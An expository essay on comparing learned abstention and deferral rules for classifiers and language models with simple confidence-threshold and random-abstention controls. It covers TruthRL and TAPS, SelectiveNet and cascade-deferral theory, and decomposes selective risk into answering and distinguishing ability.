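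Kim and colleagues' rule narrowly beat a threshold tuned on the test data. A team whose rule loses to such a threshold may object that nobody can tune on future cases, but whether the objection holds depends on how the threshold was chosen. Kim and colleagues chose the one that matched their rule's FPR. This gives the control little advantage, because it sets how cautious the control is without favouring a threshold that happens to have high recall. If they had chosen the most accurate threshold on the test data, the control would have had a real advantage, and a narrow loss for the learned rule would mean little.

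A threshold chosen on validation data avoids the complaint, but its FPR will usually differ somewhat on the test data. Matching the alert rate on the test data is a good compromise because it only requires counting alerts. To choose which system to deploy, the team should set both systems' thresholds on validation data and compare their total costs on the test data.

### A simple score at the same coverage

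For a classifier that abstains, the equivalent control withholds the answers with the lowest confidence until its coverage matches that of the learned rule. The confidence score can be very simple. Doku also reports on a model that uses 295 features of a visit to an online shop to decide whether the system is confident enough to act. The model accepts 80 per cent of 20,000 visits, and 4.40 per cent of the accepted visits end in a purchase, compared with 3.70 per cent of all visits. It therefore beats random selection, which would stay at 3.70 per cent on average.

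The length of the visit does at least as well. The longest 30 per cent of visits include about 614 of the 740 purchases in the data, a purchase rate of 10.24 per cent. Doku argues that the model is more practical because it acts on many more visits. But if the shop accepted those long visits and then added others at random until it reached 80 per cent of all visits, it would capture about 704 purchases on average, about as many as the model. Adding the next-longest visits instead of random ones would probably capture more.

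### Better answers or better abstention?

In an October 2026 study of language models, Zhang and colleagues go furthest in separating these explanations. They compare two ways of making a model abstain. In abstention training, the model learns both to answer and to say that it doesn't know. In selective answering, the model answers every question, and a separate confidence score determines which answers to withhold. A model trained to abstain has a single coverage, so Zhang and colleagues adjust the confidence threshold until selective answering has the same coverage.

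Abstention training can lower the error rate in two ways. The model may get more questions right, or it may withhold more of the answers that would have been wrong. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues compare the trained model's response to each question with the answer the model gave before training. The number of errors that remain is the original number, minus the net number that training corrected, minus the number of originally wrong answers that the model now withholds. Dividing by the number of questions answered gives

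*r*(*c*) = *r*<sub>0</sub>/*c* − *G*<sub>ans</sub> − [(1 − *c*)/*c*] × *G*<sub>dis</sub>

Here *r*(*c*) is the selective risk at coverage *c*, and *r*<sub>0</sub> is the error rate of the original model when it answers every question. *G*<sub>ans</sub>, the answering ability, is the number of wrong answers that became right minus the number of right answers that became wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. *G*<sub>dis</sub>, the distinguishing ability, is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong.

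Random abstention changes no answers and withholds a fair sample of the questions, so *G*<sub>ans</sub> is zero and *G*<sub>dis</sub> equals *r*<sub>0</sub> on average. The formula then gives the usual flat line at *r*<sub>0</sub>. Subtracting the formula from *r*<sub>0</sub> shows how much a method gains over random abstention:

*r*<sub>0</sub> − *r*(*c*) = *G*<sub>ans</sub> + [(1 − *c*)/*c*] × (*G*<sub>dis</sub> − *r*<sub>0</sub>)

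Only the second term comes from the choice of questions. If an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of 0, this term multiplied by *c* is the rule's selectivity. A comparison with random abstention attributes both terms to the rule.

### What TruthRL learned

The main abstention-trained model in the study is TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning. Its standard form gives the model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues compare TruthRL with three confidence scores. The first is the average log-probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. The second, P(True), comes from asking the model whether its answer is true. The third, semantic entropy, comes from sampling ten more answers and measuring how much they differ in meaning.

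The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, with every method answering 72.7 per cent of the questions. The figures for random abstention, and the risks for log-probability and P(True), are calculated from the formula and the published results.

| Method | Answering ability | Share of withheld answers that were wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random abstention | 0 | 39.8% | 39.8% |
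| Log-probability | 0 | 43.8% | 38.3% |
| P(True) | 0 | 75.4% | 26.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 86.8% | 22.1% |
| TruthRL | 6.1 points | 86.2% | 16.2% |

TruthRL's risk is 23.6 points lower than that of random abstention. About 17.4 of those points come from abstaining on the right questions, and 6.1 come from better answers. Semantic entropy, which requires no training, gains 17.7 points from its choice of questions. So TruthRL did learn when to abstain, but a threshold on a good confidence score would have chosen the questions just as well.

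Across three models and three sets of factual questions, an average of 84.3 per cent of the answers that TruthRL withheld had been wrong, compared with 84.6 per cent for semantic entropy, 74.8 per cent for P(True) and 59.5 per cent for log-probability. TruthRL's answering ability was positive in all nine settings and averaged 5.1 points.

The published risks imply that random abstention would have averaged about 55 per cent, so the log-probability threshold was only slightly better than chance on average, and it was slightly worse in two of the nine settings. If Zhang and colleagues had used this threshold as their only confidence control, TruthRL would have seemed almost 25 points better at choosing what to withhold. A team should therefore try several confidence scores, choose the best one on validation data, and compare its rule with that score.

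Two other abstention-trained systems, R-Tuning and UCPO, show that beating random abstention can mean little. Their average risks were 29.0 and 32.0 per cent, more than 20 points below random abstention. But semantic entropy applied to the original models had lower average risks at the same coverages, 23.6 and 24.6 per cent.

One weakness of the split between answering and distinguishing is that every withheld question is scored by the original model's answer. If training taught TruthRL the answer to a question but it abstained anyway, the formula counts that as a good abstention. TruthRL's ability to recognise its own errors could therefore be somewhat lower than 84.3 per cent. It could also be higher, if training replaced some correct answers with wrong ones that TruthRL then withheld. Checking this would require making the trained model answer the questions it declined.

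### Training for accuracy and adding a threshold

If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, a model trained only to answer well should match it once it has a good threshold for abstaining. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a two-stage method called TAPS. They first trained the model with 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so abstaining scored no better than a wrong answer. A simple classifier then used the model's internal activity to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct, and the system withheld the answers with the lowest estimates.

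They compared TAPS with TruthRL in 27 cases, using three different rewards for abstaining in each of the nine settings. TAPS had a lower risk in 17 of them, and its average risk was 1.5 points lower. The advantage comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers. On that model, TAPS had a lower risk in all nine comparisons, by 5.1 points on average. On the other two models, it had a lower risk in eight of 18, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher. The 27 cases also reuse the same questions and starting models, so they are much weaker evidence than 27 separate experiments.

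TAPS seems to be about as good as TruthRL on two models and better on the third. It also lets a team change the coverage without retraining, so advocates of abstention training bear the burden of proof. But TAPS still involves some learning, because its classifier is trained on answers labelled right or wrong. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the classifier with semantic entropy, which needs no labels, the average lead over TruthRL shrank to 0.2 points.

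They also added a threshold to TruthRL on Qwen3-8B, withholding some of the answers it had chosen to give. At low coverage, this combination was competitive with TAPS on two of the three question sets, and sometimes better. TAPS did better at higher coverage. Abstention training may therefore contribute something that a threshold alone doesn't, at least at low coverage.

### The same finding for image classifiers

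Zhang and colleagues cite a precedent from 2023, when Feng and colleagues found that image classifiers trained with a reject option can improve because the classifier is stronger, not because it rejects better. SelectiveNet, for example, has an extra output that learns whether to accept each prediction, but it does better when engineers ignore that output and withhold predictions whose most likely class has a low probability. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) reports the same pattern, and adds that the built-in selector of another system, Deep Gamblers, tends to overfit when coverage is low. Training with a reject option can still be worthwhile because it can produce a stronger classifier.

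Older comparisons often hid this by giving each rule its own classifier. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) compares a network that has an extra class for abstention with an ordinary network that abstains using a probability threshold. Both classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

| Coverage | Error rate, new method | Error rate, probability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.05% | 6.79% |
| 95% | 3.37% | 4.55% |
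| 90% | 1.93% | 2.89% |

At 90 per cent coverage the new method leads by 0.96 points, but it already leads by 0.74 when neither system abstains. Among the tenth of predictions that each system withholds, the error rates are also close, at about 43 per cent for the new method and 42 per cent for the threshold. The new method may still be the better selector, because its classifier makes fewer errors, which makes them harder to find. Applying both rules to the same network's predictions would show which one selects better.

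### When a learned rule should win

These results don't mean that a threshold is always enough. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, study systems in which a small model answers first and may pass the case to a larger one. They prove that the best rule defers a case *x* when

P(second model is right on *x*) − P(first model is right on *x*) > *c*

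where *c* is now the cost of calling the second model. A confidence threshold looks only at the first model. It matches the best rule at every deferral rate if ranking cases by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second.

In the invented example below, the first model is least reliable on birds, so a confidence threshold defers birds first, then dogs, then cars.

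| Photograph | First model right | General expert right | Gain | Dog specialist right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 90% | 95% | +5 | 40% | −50 |
| Dog | 70% | 95% | +25 | 98% | +28 |
| Bird | 50% | 95% | +45 | 35% | −15 |

The threshold defers in exactly the right order for the general expert, so no learned rule could improve on it. But it loses accuracy with the dog specialist because it defers the birds first. A rule that had learned what the specialist is good at would defer the dogs first.

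Jitkrittum and colleagues identify two more situations in which a learned rule should help. If some labels are random, the first model has low confidence on those cases but the second can do no better, so deferring them wastes money. The test cases may also differ from the training data in a way that affects one model more than the other. To create this kind of shift, they trained two image classifiers on 500 photographs of each common class and 50 of each rare one, then tested them on equal numbers of photographs from each class. The larger model was more accurate on the rare classes, and a learned rule found more of the cases worth deferring.

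The learned rule is a small network that takes only the first model's output probabilities as input and predicts how much better the second model would do. In experiments with a model specialized in dogs, noisy labels and shifted data, it beat the confidence threshold over a wide range of deferral rates. With two ordinary models and clean data, it made little or no difference.

A learned rule can also fail. If the second model's errors follow no pattern that the rule can detect, the rule provides no useful information beyond the first model's confidence. The rule can also overfit. When the specialist was trained on 8 per cent of the photographs without dogs, one learned rule did well on its training data and badly on new photographs, even though its two hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units.

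A system that abstains has no second model to learn about. Jitkrittum and colleagues treat abstention as deferral to an expert who is always right, in which case the best rule is Chow's threshold on the probability of a correct answer. A learned abstention rule can therefore beat a confidence threshold on the same answers only if the confidence score ranks them badly. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that TruthRL's advantage in choosing which questions to answer disappeared as the confidence scores improved. Learned rules may have more to gain where confidence scores rank answers badly, for example on data that change over time. On Doku's later film ratings, withholding the quarter of predictions on which five models disagreed most lowered the error from 1.024 to 1.001, whereas the simple count did worse than chance.

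### Choosing how much to defer

All these controls take their deferral rate from the learned rule. A defender of the rule can fairly object that choosing the rate is itself a skill, which these comparisons don't measure. If a rule has learned that 30 per cent is the right amount to defer, a random draw at 30 per cent also benefits from that knowledge.

The solution is to measure the two skills separately. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this for people who receive advice from an AI system and can follow it or keep their own answer. It compares each person's result with two ideals: the best possible result at any rate of following the advice, and the best possible result at the rate the person chose. The gap between the two ideals is the loss from choosing the wrong rate. The gap between the second ideal and the person's result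 is the loss from following the advice in the wrong cases.

For example, the machine alone reads six of the bank's ten cheques correctly, and the bank could get nine right by passing only cheques 1, 3 and 6 to the clerk. Suppose the rule passes on only the two most doubtful, cheques 1 and 2. The clerk corrects the first but not the second, so the bank gets seven right. The best choice of two cheques would have given eight. The rule therefore falls two short of nine, one because it defers too few cheques and one because it chooses badly.

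Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI system's help. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that people relied on the system too much when it explained its answers. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the advice more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the advice on the wrong questions. Because a benchmark that uses the known answers sets a standard no real decision-maker could reach, Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more conservative benchmark, which groups similar cases together, and reached the same conclusions.

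TruthRL seems to be poor at setting its abstention rate. If a wrong answer scores −1 and a correct one scores 1, a model that maximises its score should answer whenever its chance of being right is above (1 + *v*)/2, where *v* is now the reward for abstaining. Raising *v* from −0.5 to 0.5 moves that cut-off from 25 to 75 per cent, so the model should answer far fewer questions. But in eight of the nine settings, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards that Zhang and colleagues tried. In the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, coverage rose from 38 to 46 per cent when it should have fallen.

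A team that believes its learned rule is good at choosing a deferral rate can test this by first assigning a penalty to each error and each deferral. It then uses validation data to set a rate separately for the learned rule and for a confidence threshold, and compares their total penalties on the test data. If the learned rule has the lower total penalty but does no better than the threshold at matched rates, its advantage comes from how often it defers. The team could then probably get the same benefit by adjusting the threshold.
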